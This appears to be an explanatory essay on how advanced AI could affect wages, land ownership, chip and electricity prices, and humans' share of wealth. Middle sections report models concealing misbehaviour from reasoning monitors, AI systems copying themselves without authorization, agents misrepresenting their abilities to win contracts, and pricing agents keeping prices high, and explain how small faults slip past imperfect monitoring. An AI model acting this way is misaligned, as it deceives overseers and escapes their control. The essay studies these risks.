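When people own all the land, machines earn just enough to keep running and people receive everything else. Even then, a person's wage covers only a quarter of what they need, and the rest comes from rent. When machines own half the land, they use their rent to build more machines, which pushes wages down further. The economy then produces three times as much as it did without machines but sustains fewer people, and output is highest when no people are left.

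A machine here helps people only if it needs less than half as much upkeep as a person doing the same work. This is because land is fixed, so an extra worker crowds the others and adds only half as much output as the average worker produces.

Machines could pass that threshold and keep improving. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that computing power per dollar has been doubling roughly every two years, while human biology changes slowly. They expect people to benefit at first, because the early competition is over things like silicon, which few people want. Competition for land and energy comes later, so we couldn't infer much about later decades from a good first one.

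In Korinek's long-run result, human wages and numbers fall towards zero as machines become more productive, with three exceptions. People are safe if they keep all the property and leave machines only their upkeep, if machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human consumption, or if machines need something that only human labour can make. The optimists in earlier sections mostly rely on people keeping their property.

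The model exaggerates the threat to the human population because it assumes that people multiply whenever they have more than they need, whereas people in rich countries have small families. But ownership matters just as much if the population stays at 100 in the numerical example. Each person would have 25 per cent more than they needed if people owned all the land, and about 6 per cent less if they owned half. Korinek and Stiglitz add that the population could decline without starvation, because people might have fewer children if they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for them.

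### Horses didn't own the pasture

Korinek (2019) compares people to horses in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*. Horses and humans lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that humans' role in production would diminish in the same way. According to RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026), the US horse population peaked at well over 20 million in the mid-1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960.

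According to a paper on the Hoover Institution website, technological progress increased the number of horses for about 6,000 years before their numbers collapsed. The paper argues that neither gains from trade nor competition among superintelligent machines would be likely to save people from a similar fate, though it concedes that the analogy has limits.

*What about the horses*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that people, like horses, could lose their livelihood without becoming worse at their work. In its account, when humans and AI systems are good at different things, more AI lets each person produce more, because AI can take over the tasks it does best. But the price of what people make may fall by more than their output rises, in which case their wages would fall too.

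The biggest difference is that horses owned nothing. When a horse's work no longer paid for its feed, its owner had no reason to keep it. Korinek's model implies the same for people who depend on wages. People who own land are like the farmer, who could replace his horses with a tractor and keep the farm. So the comparison is a good warning about lost wages, but it doesn't show that people with property would end up like horses.

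### Land that people may not sell

People own the land now, so machines could own it only if people gave it up or lost it. Korinek and Stiglitz see two reasons people might sell. People may be less patient than AI systems, and an AI system that can earn more from a plot will offer more for it than another person would. A family could sell a house for $1 million, live well on the money for twenty years and then find that a similar house cost $100 million.

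Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy is to stop people from selling scarce resources to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Someone who lives on their own land and can't sell it doesn't have to worry about its price. Energy needs a different rule because people use it up, so they suggest permanent rights to a certain amount of energy each year. Governments could instead pay everyone a subsistence income and raise it regularly as scarce resources get more expensive. Korinek also suggests steering technological progress, and notes that technology might reduce the income people need to subsist.

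The income would be more flexible, because someone with a reserved plot can't exchange part of it for medical treatment. But somebody has to keep paying the income, and raise it a hundredfold if land becomes a hundred times as expensive.

Taxing scarce resources could cover the cost. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, concludes that the owners of factors that can't be reproduced, such as land, ultimately earn the whole surplus from technology that replaces workers. He adds that governments can tax those factors without distorting production. A tax on shoe factories discourages firms from building them, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. If machines owned all the land in the two-good example, a 45 per cent tax on rents would raise 900 and double what people could spend.

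All these remedies depend on somebody enforcing them. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that they assume superintelligent machines wouldn't use their powers to cancel human property rights.

### A small share when food is scarce

Scarcity also weakens Bostrom's claim that even a tiny fraction of an enormous output would make people rich. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) objects that output might grow astronomically, for example in online services, while food remained scarce. If other uses competed with food for the same resources, prices could rise until a tiny share of income bought only a tiny amount of food. Most people might not benefit from the growth, or even survive it. He mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines, when crops that could have fed people were made into fuel.

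The objection is correct if food prices rise fast enough. In the earlier example, a household's income rises tenfold while total output rises a thousandfold. If the household initially spends 10 per cent of its income on food, it can still feed itself when food costs ten times as much. At a hundred times the original price, food takes its whole income. If the price rises a thousandfold, in line with total output, the household can buy only a tenth of the food it needs.

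But food prices wouldn't have to rise nearly that much. An economy could earn vast sums from online services without using much farmland, so food might hardly become more expensive. Farmers could also respond to higher prices by growing more on each acre. Food would become a thousand times as expensive only if machines demanded enormous amounts of farmland, or of the energy and water that farming needs, and technology failed to provide substitutes.

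Pueyo thinks extremely advanced technology could reduce most shortages to a shortage of energy, because with enough energy an economy could recover minerals or manufacture substitutes for biological products. Korinek and Stiglitz note that humanity uses only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches Earth, and that machines might eventually collect more from space. Pueyo argues that the extra energy might relieve shortages only briefly, because waste heat limits how much energy an economy can use on Earth.

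Pueyo's argument also implies that firms might keep people on for some jobs if machines became expensive to build. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need minerals that are becoming scarcer. The jobs would probably not be good ones, however, because Pueyo expects firms to push wages down towards the minimum people need to survive and work.

### Phones without memory

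Large populations of own-account agents do not exist yet. The closest current cases involve data centres, which companies own and which mostly serve people. Households that pay more for a phone because of data centres may therefore also benefit as users of AI. Still, these cases show how quickly supply responds when new buyers with a lot of money enter a market.

Memory chips are the clearest example. Phones, laptops and AI servers all use DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported in November 2026 that global DRAM revenue had risen by 369 per cent in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, while shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent. This implies that the average price rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, though part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive types of memory.

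Manufacturers have cut back on phones. Shipments of the main processor chips for phones will fall by nearly 20 per cent in 2026, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026). Cheap phones are the most affected. *Bad news for hardware buyers* (Amir, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC expects about two-thirds of phones under $200 to disappear by 2027.

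If memory becomes four and a half times as expensive, a $100 phone that contains $15 worth of memory costs over $50 more to make, and a $1,000 phone that contains $60 worth costs $210 more. The cheap phone's price has to rise by about half and the expensive one's by about a fifth, and people who buy $100 phones are the least able to pay extra. As with the hearing aid, they can lose the product because other buyers have bid up the price of something it needs.

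Some of the decline in phone shipments may have causes other than AI. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a compilation written by an AI model, lists IDC's forecasts for phone shipments in 2026. In November 2025 IDC expected a fall of 0.9 per cent, and by August 2026 it expected 16.7 per cent. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a rough measure of the damage from the memory shortage, but other bad news during those months could account for some of it.

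Memory is a reproducible good in the long run, since manufacturers can build more factories, but supply may take several years to catch up with demand. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) reports that Samsung's finance chief expects shortages to deepen in 2027 and supplies to stay tight through 2028. Hetzscholdt's compilation reports that data centres have already reserved most of the 2027 output of several kinds of memory under long-term contracts.

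Better technology could also ease the shortage without new factories. In Song's simulations, the rent on a fixed stock of computing equipment falls almost to zero if the equipment can do more and more work, but rises by about a third if there is a hard limit on how much it can process.

### Electricity near data centres

Electricity is more complicated, because new demand can make it cheaper. Much of a household's bill covers power lines and other fixed costs, which a new data centre can help pay. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres slightly reduced average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. It finds that a 10 per cent increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4 per cent.

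A simple comparison between states could be misleading, because companies may choose places where they expect cheap electricity. Watten and colleagues therefore used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate differences in data centre growth that were unrelated to electricity prices. This works only if, after accounting for population and economic output, the planned highways affected today's rates through data centre growth alone. Their paper also shows how easy it is to blame data centres for rate increases that have other causes. Average rates in California rose by nearly 40 per cent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfires, although the state had relatively little data centre growth.

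More recent evidence looks worse for households. PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million customers from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in future years. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. Household bills rose by a much smaller percentage, because these costs make up about a fifth of what customers pay for the electricity itself. In Illinois, the charge for electricity itself was 29 to 50 per cent higher in 2026 than two years earlier.

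PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Consumers for a Better Grid (2026), a campaign group, also blames PJM for being slow to connect new power plants. The two causes compounded each other, as data centres would have raised the price much less if new plants had opened in time.

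*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much difference new supply could make in Texas. It models 371 announced data centre projects, which together would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Assuming the same weather as in 2023, households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer if companies could build new gas plants only at existing sites, and an extra 0.92 cents if they could also build them next to the data centres. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay an extra $16.40 a month in the first case and $9.20 in the second.

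These projections vary with the weather. Across the five years of weather data that Zhou and colleagues used, the increase without the additional gas sites ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. The increase also depends on how many of the announced data centres companies build. With only three-quarters of the planned demand, the part of the increase that comes from wholesale prices would be 0.76 cents instead of 1.12.

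## Whether competition keeps AI production directed at human wants

When memory chips or electricity run short, people lose out to buyers with more money. Even when nobody outbids them, people could go without if AI systems ran production, made the wrong things and hid this from their owners. Competition should prevent that, because a firm that makes things nobody wants loses money. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which competition fails to prevent it and people end up with nothing to consume.

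### An economy of self-copying machines

The model contains machines, electricity and a consumption good called bread. A machine uses electricity to produce either bread or new machines, and it wears out after one period. The supply of electricity is fixed. People own all the electricity and all the firms, and they spend what they earn on bread. The machines own nothing and buy nothing for themselves.

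Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, but the machine's software determines what it makes. The software is described by a single number, *h*. The machine puts its first *h* units of output into copies of itself and uses the rest to make bread. It loads its own software onto every copy, so the copies behave the same way.

As an illustration, suppose that

output = 4*HE* ÷ (*H* + *E*)

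where *H* is the number of machines and *E* is the amount of electricity. This simplifies the paper's assumptions, under which the first sliver of machinery is almost infinitely productive. Here an extra machine never adds more than 4 units. With one unit of electricity, the possibilities include:

| Machines | Output | Output needed to replace the machines | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
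| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one machine. With three, the economy produces 50% more than with one, but all of the output goes into replacing machines, so it is a machine-only economy even though people own everything in it.

In the best outcome, a machine, a unit of bread and a unit of electricity can each sell for $1. A firm pays $1 for its machine and $1 for electricity, then sells one copy of the machine and one unit of bread for $2 in total, so it breaks even. People earn $1 by selling their electricity and spend it on bread.

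Now suppose that a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 units of bread. Machines and bread sell for the same price, so its owner still earns $2 and has no reason to object. But the faulty machines multiply by 1.1 in every generation, or about 117-fold in 50 generations. If one machine in a million had the fault at first, the faulty machines would be as numerous as the ordinary ones after about 145 generations. By then more machines would be sharing the same electricity, so each would produce less. Every machine makes its copies first, so the shortfall would reduce bread output until there were three machines and no bread.

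### When prices can stop the spread

Whether the market can get rid of the faulty machines depends on what buyers know about the software. If the software is transparent, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose that a machine that makes more than one copy sells for nothing. A firm could get a faulty machine for free, but it would then spend $1 on electricity to make $0.90 worth of bread and some worthless copies. It would do better to leave the machine unplugged, so the fault dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that with such prices, the best outcome is stable.

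But transparency doesn't guarantee such prices. In the same model, every type of machine could sell for $1, and firms would then have no reason to avoid the faulty ones, even though everyone could identify them. McAllester's optimum, in which prices guide every process in an automated economy, likewise assumes that a process makes what its owner expects.

If the software is completely opaque, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The best outcome is still possible, but it is unstable because any machine that makes more than one copy will outgrow the others. The only stable outcome is the machine-only economy, where each machine gets just enough electricity to make one copy. No fault can make a machine multiply faster than that, and a machine that went back to making some bread would leave fewer copies and disappear.

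In the most realistic case, which lies in between, buyers can't read the software but can measure, slightly inaccurately, how many machines the seller's machine produced. Ely and Szentes find that unless the measurements are perfect, the only stable outcome is the one with no human consumption, so even very accurate measurements don't bring the outcome close to the transparent one.

### Why a small deviation gets through

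Suppose that the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards those limits. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so it can give any reading between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that reads 1.08 could therefore be ordinary, and only a reading above 1.1 shows that a machine is faulty. Suppose also that buyers respond as harshly as they can and scrap every machine that reads above 1.1.

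| Extra copies a faulty machine makes | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Growth in faulty machines per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | +0.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | about 0 |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

The market easily eliminates machines that make 10 per cent too many copies of themselves, but machines that make 1 per cent too many spread. This is because doubling a small deviation doubles the number of extra copies but quadruples the chance of being caught. If the deviation is small enough, the gain from extra copies always exceeds the expected loss from being caught. Better measurement reduces the size of the deviations that survive, but cannot eliminate them entirely.

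Ely and Szentes's theorem assumes that measurement errors near the limits are vanishingly rare. If errors were instead equally likely anywhere within the limits, a machine that made 1 per cent too many copies would have a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, and its kind would shrink by 4 per cent per generation.

The theorem also concerns which way the economy moves, not how fast. In the table, the machines that make 1 per cent too many copies would need about 2,800 generations to grow from one in a million to half of the total, or 700 years if a generation lasts three months. With errors a tenth as large, even the fastest-spreading fault would need about 280,000 generations. Good monitoring could therefore delay the spread of faults for a long time even if it couldn't make the best outcome stable. Ely and Szentes don't trace what would happen once faulty machines became common and buyers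 began to distrust high readings.

This failure can occur even when humans are not a minority. People begin as the only final consumers, they own all the wealth, and no AI agent buying on its own account bids against them. In Korinek's model, by contrast, people lose out because machines own part of the land. Here the failure comes entirely from hidden behaviour, so laws that kept land and companies under human ownership wouldn't prevent it. In the machine-only outcome, people still own all the electricity, but its price is zero because nobody can use it to make anything people want.

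### Whether owners could correct their machines

That zero price also shows how much the result depends on the assumption that firms can't choose how a machine divides its output. A firm that could make even one machine bake bread would get its machines and electricity for free. Ely and Szentes find that in a version of the economy without AI, where firms do choose the split, the only equilibrium is the efficient one. In their AI economy, however, people can unplug a machine but can't change its software.

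Real companies can also retrain an AI system, replace it with a competitor's or give it a narrower job. They would have evidence beyond the readings from individual machines, because people would notice if the supply of bread fell across the country. No single firm in the model has a reason to investigate, because its own machine breaks even, but a government or an industry body would have one.

The assumption of exact self-copying also doesn't fit today's AI very well. Developers usually train a new model instead of letting the old one install itself on new hardware. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training towards a set objective as the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. It adds that developers and users replacing systems based on their performance after release could matter more in future. A fault that helped one model spread would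 not necessarily survive the training of its successor.

However, retraining can hide a fault. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) also mentions tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them.

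### Breeding AI like farm animals

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that companies and armies will keep whichever AI systems compete best, so AI will evolve to be selfish and hungry for power, as many animals have. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this happens only when nobody directs the evolution. Most dogs, for example, are friendly because breeders killed the ones that attacked people or kept them from having puppies.

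A population is domesticated, by their definition, as long as humans control its reproduction. AI meets this definition today because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Competition between AI developers doesn't remove that control. Similarly, airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators require it.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe. An army could breed AI to kill, much as some people breed dogs to fight. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

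This reply works better against Hendrycks's argument than against Ely and Szentes's. Ely and Szentes's machines are already domesticated in an important sense, because people decide which of them get electricity. Faulty machines can still spread if they make slightly too many copies and pass inspection, even if they aren't selfish or aggressive.

Boudry and Friederich discuss hidden faults, pointing out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Müller and colleagues object that testers can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that the same was true of all breeding until recently.

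The two sides also disagree about what breeders select for. Farmers mostly wanted traits such as better milk, which didn't help a cow escape. AI developers want intelligence, which might help an AI system deceive them or escape their control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of an earlier paper by Müller and colleagues. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, gives the counterexample of chess programs, which now far surpass grandmasters but are no harder to control. However, it is easy to check who won a game of chess, and the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model have no such test.

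Breeders do have one advantage over those buyers. A farmer who breeds only from the cows with the best milk records favours every small improvement, even if the records are inaccurate, because a slightly better cow is slightly more likely to be chosen. Ely and Szentes's buyers treat all machines with acceptable readings alike, so a small fault barely reduces a machine's chance of being bought.

Lo and Zhao's model shows how much this matters. They compare AI systems that spend part of their resources on helping people with systems that spend everything on their own growth. People reward a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how well they can tell the two apart. Selection favours systems that always help if

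(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

where *c* is the cost of helping and *B* is the reward, both as fractions of what a system would otherwise have for growth. If helping costs 10 per cent and people are right 90 per cent of the time, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough.

Imperfect monitoring can still work here because a system that reduces how often it helps by 1 per cent loses 1 per cent of the extra reward it earns by helping. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, a machine that deviates by 1 per cent loses only half as much as it gains. A rule that charged machines in proportion to their readings might therefore succeed where market prices fail.

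Even without regular rewards, selection may favour some helpfulness if people rescue the helpful systems after breakdowns. Suppose a breakdown hits all the copies of a system at once in 2 per cent of generations and, as before, helping puts a system at a 10 per cent disadvantage. Systems would then help at most 20 per cent of the time. They wouldn't help at all unless people could identify the helpful ones at least 86 per cent of the time. Even if people always identified the helpful systems correctly, the incentive would vanish once systems could restore themselves about a fifth as well as people could restore them.

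People may also stop checking which systems deserve a reward, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from more helpful AI whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao find that when people share the benefits equally, selection favours those who leave the checking to others. Keeping the rewards accurate would probably require something like an inspection agency that everyone pays for.

Whether AI serves consumers also depends on who breeds it. Boudry concedes that some firms may select AI for its power to hold people's attention, and compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He doesn't count this as blind evolution, since people intend it. But cigarette buyers are still worse off, so human control over AI's reproduction doesn't guarantee that AI will serve consumers. If own-account agents began choosing which AI systems to copy and run, they would become the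 breeders, and the farming analogy would no longer be reassuring.

### Getting what the market pays for

Markets can select for behaviour that nobody wants. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran small markets in which twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one that used an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

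Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong. In one version of the market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The agents didn't know these rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

| Market | Correct answers in round 1 | Correct answers in round 25 |
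|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% |

The market that charged for tokens rewarded short answers rather than wrong ones, but this model gets more sums wrong when it writes out less of its working. By the last rounds, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". The rise in accuracy in the market without payments wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may itself have raised accuracy, which makes the collapse under token charges more striking.

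The experiment supports both Boudry and Friederich and their critics. When wrong answers cost money, selection served the customer very well, although nobody designed the better instructions or looked inside the model. Selection failed the customer when any answer earned money, whether right or wrong. Few customers would keep buying sums that were wrong 90 per cent of the time, but many can't tell good medical or financial advice from bad. Competition between AI producers will therefore probably serve people best where they can check what they get.

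Sellers may also learn to mislead the people who do check. In another experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, agents bidding for contracts could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

### Delegated agents that misread their users

People may delegate the checking to agents, which can compare far more products than a person can. Because nobody can list their preferences for every possible purchase, an agent has to guess what its user wants, and it will sometimes guess wrong. This problem is milder than the one Ely and Szentes describe.

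Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm from agents' mistakes. A user may get the wrong things, as if they had chosen badly themselves. The mistakes may also change prices, so firms can no longer use prices to judge what people want. Prices stay accurate if each shopper is too small to affect them and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose a million people each want ten bags of coffee a year, and each person's agent mistakenly buys either nine or eleven, with equal probability. Everyone gets the wrong amount, but total sales will typically be within about 1,000 bags of the correct 10 million, an error of 0.01 per cent. The price of coffee barely moves, and roasters produce the right amount.

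If all the agents used the same model and it bought eleven bags for everyone, sales would be 11 million. Roasters would expand and take land and workers from things people wanted more. Even people who did their own shopping might have to pay more for coffee. The errors also have to be independent to cancel out. If the shared model were equally likely to buy too much or too little, the average error would be zero, but total sales would be either 9 million or 11 million, never 10 million.

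Errors are therefore more dangerous when a few models do most of the shopping. Hadfield and Koh also mention agents biased towards certain marketplaces and outsiders who manipulate what agents choose. Either would push many purchases in the same direction, so the errors wouldn't cancel out however many shoppers there were.

Agents may do worse where tastes are complicated. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for a match on people's behalf. The clones can consider unlimited candidates, but they represent their users slightly inaccurately. If enough qualities matter in a match, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. Few qualities matter when buying coffee, but many do when choosing a school or a home.

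Some errors help consumers by lowering prices. Hadfield and Koh describe research in which an AI adviser deliberately biases its recommendations so that a monopolist has to charge less. In another model, agents make the purchases themselves, and their mistakes change demand in a way that lowers prices. Consumers can gain more from this than they lose from the mistakes. Agents that search with little effort and know more about what is on offer should also make sellers compete harder.

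But sellers will have agents too. Hadfield and Koh report that AI pricing agents acting independently have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated experiments. They also report real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. In such a market, firms would still make what people wanted, but people would pay more for it.

### What shopping agents respond to

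Experiments suggest that today's shopping agents make systematic errors. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop on a realistic website and varied the prices, ratings and psychological nudges (cues that influence a choice without improving the product). The agents' choices shifted substantially and in predictable directions.

Most users would want their agent to prefer a cheaper or better-rated product, so responding to prices and ratings isn't a mistake in itself. The response to nudges is more worrying. Cherep and colleagues point out that the agents are strongly biased even though they don't have the mental limitations that explain such biases in people, and warn that shopping agents could inherit and amplify human biases.

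Predictable errors don't cancel out, because a nudge that moves one agent towards a product will probably move other agents built on the same model towards it too. Sellers can also exploit these errors. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) anticipates that sellers will use AI to tailor their product listings to how buyers' agents choose. A firm might then gain more by rewording its listing than by improving its product.

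Users could correct this by switching to better agents, but only if they noticed the difference. In Project Deal, participants with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as participants with the stronger model did. Agents that please their users could therefore do well in the market even if they bought badly. Tests that compared an agent's purchases with what its user would have chosen after careful thought would give users a better basis for switching and developers a reason to reduce the errors.

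## Whether humans would keep their wealth and spending

Even a perfect shopping agent can't help people who have no money to spend. Most working adults live mainly on wages, and AI could shrink wages to a tiny share of total income even if the average worker's pay never fell.

### Wages with a ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, or compute. Compute is scarce, so using it to replace a worker means giving up something else it could have produced. A firm will therefore keep a worker who costs less than the compute needed to replace them, which puts a ceiling on wages:

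highest wage = output per unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose a unit of compute produces $5,000 worth of output a year and it takes ten units to replace one person. Nobody can then earn more than $50,000. In an economy with 100 workers who all earn that much:

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
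| 10,000 | $55 million | $50,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | about $5 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% |

Pay is the same in every row, but in the last one the owners of compute receive 99.9 per cent of all income.

The fall could take a while to begin. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all of today's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the capacity of eight billion brains negligible by comparison.

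Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or moving goods. He shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, may be left entirely to people. Those jobs pay less than the ceiling, however, because firms leave them to people only while people are cheaper than compute.

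Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to and be better off. This argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the rest of the economy is bidding for, which is why wages can fall towards zero in Korinek's model but not in Restrepo's. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. So in both models, people are safe if they keep the land.

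### Paying for a person

Restrepo thinks that enough compute can make up for the lack of a "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and doubts that anyone would insist on a human instead. Imas thinks that for some products, a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. In *What Will Be Scarce?* he calls these products the relational sector and expects spending to shift towards them as machines make everything else cheap. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

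A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. On Patel's podcast, Imas described a doctor whose insurance forms and calls to drug companies are all automated. If patients will pay more for the doctor to deliver the diagnosis in person, the doctor still has a job.

Imas has tested this idea with an art print that participants could buy with their own money. Each participant saw only one version of the offer, in which the print was made by either a person or an AI system and was either the only copy or one of 500. Imas said on the podcast that people valued the single human-made print much more highly than the single AI-made one. They offered a lot less for the human-made print if there were 500 copies, which he attributes to losing the sense of a connection with the artist, but the number of copies made no difference to the AI-made print. The summary of his essay gives figures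 that don't quite match this, with exclusivity adding 44 per cent to the value of human-made art and 21 per cent to that of AI-made art, but in both accounts the human-made print gained more from being the only copy.

This is more encouraging for people who make a few things for a few customers than for those whose work sells in thousands of identical copies. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews other experiments in which people liked the same painting less when they believed a machine had made it. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

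What people say they would pay is weak evidence of what they would actually pay, though. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 654 participants could finish reading a short story only by giving up money or effort. They gave up just as much when they believed that AI had written the story, yet almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for an AI-written one.

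### Where the extra spending might go

Even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect on the labour share. Trammell, the economist who debated Imas on the podcast, gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods each person consumes and *L* the amount of human work, and suppose that

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

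where *e* is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work never more than 1. But there is only so much human work to go round, while machines keep multiplying. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value a little more of each, their spending divides as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Share of spending that goes on human work |
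|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their money on things like concerts.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because people would have to tire of everything machines make. His Mongolian economist made the same mistake by forgetting that there would be new things to buy. New automated goods could absorb the extra spending before people ever reach the lower rows of the table. Other goods that don't depend on human work, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, will also stay scarce. In contests, people also spend to have more than their rivals. If both sides in a lawsuit can afford a thousand times as much AI legal help, neither can safely stop paying for it.

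He adds that human services take up customers' time. He thinks that rich people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't ride with a human driver even if the ride were free, any more than most people would go back to slow, bumpy horses. As machine-made entertainment improves, an evening at a human concert means giving up something better. Imas agrees that his relational sector could grow a lot while the labour share fell, and he told Patel that nobody has collected the willingness-to-pay data that would settle the matter.

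People also can't sustain their incomes just by selling services to one another. Patel pointed out that only humans want a human barista, so the money people pay one another gradually passes to the machine economy. Suppose people have no income from property and spend 70 per cent of their money on each other's services and 30 per cent on machine-made goods. If own-account agents buy nothing from people, the first $100 becomes $70 of wages, then $49, then $34. An outside income of $100 a year would support about $333 of annual spending, because people would spend part of it on one another again and again. That income would have to continue each year, and in a largely automated economy it would have to come from property or transfers.

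### How the human share of wealth changes

Suppose people's wealth earns a return *r* each year and they consume a fraction *c* of it. Their wealth then grows at the rate *r* − *c*. If the total wealth of the economy grows at the rate *g*,

growth of the human ownership share = *r* − *c* − *g*

This leaves out wages and transfers, which would slow the decline. When *r* equals *g*, the share falls at the rate *c*, as Sharma also derived in August 2026. Any spending out of wealth then reduces people's share.

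Suppose wealth earns a return of 10 per cent a year, the economy also grows by 10 per cent a year, and people consume 2 per cent of their wealth annually. With continuous compounding, the human ownership share falls over 100 years to *e*^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent, of its starting value. Human wealth still grows by a factor of *e*^8, or nearly 3,000, and spending grows by the same factor because it is a fixed fraction of wealth.

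This example supports both sides of the dispute. If people want reproducible goods whose prices stay stable, the comfortable human minority that Hanson and Caplan describe would be richer than anyone alive today. Kulveit and colleagues would call the same century a severe case of relative disempowerment. If land prices kept pace with total wealth, they would rise about 22,000-fold, and people who had to rent or buy land could afford only 13.5 per cent as much of it as before.

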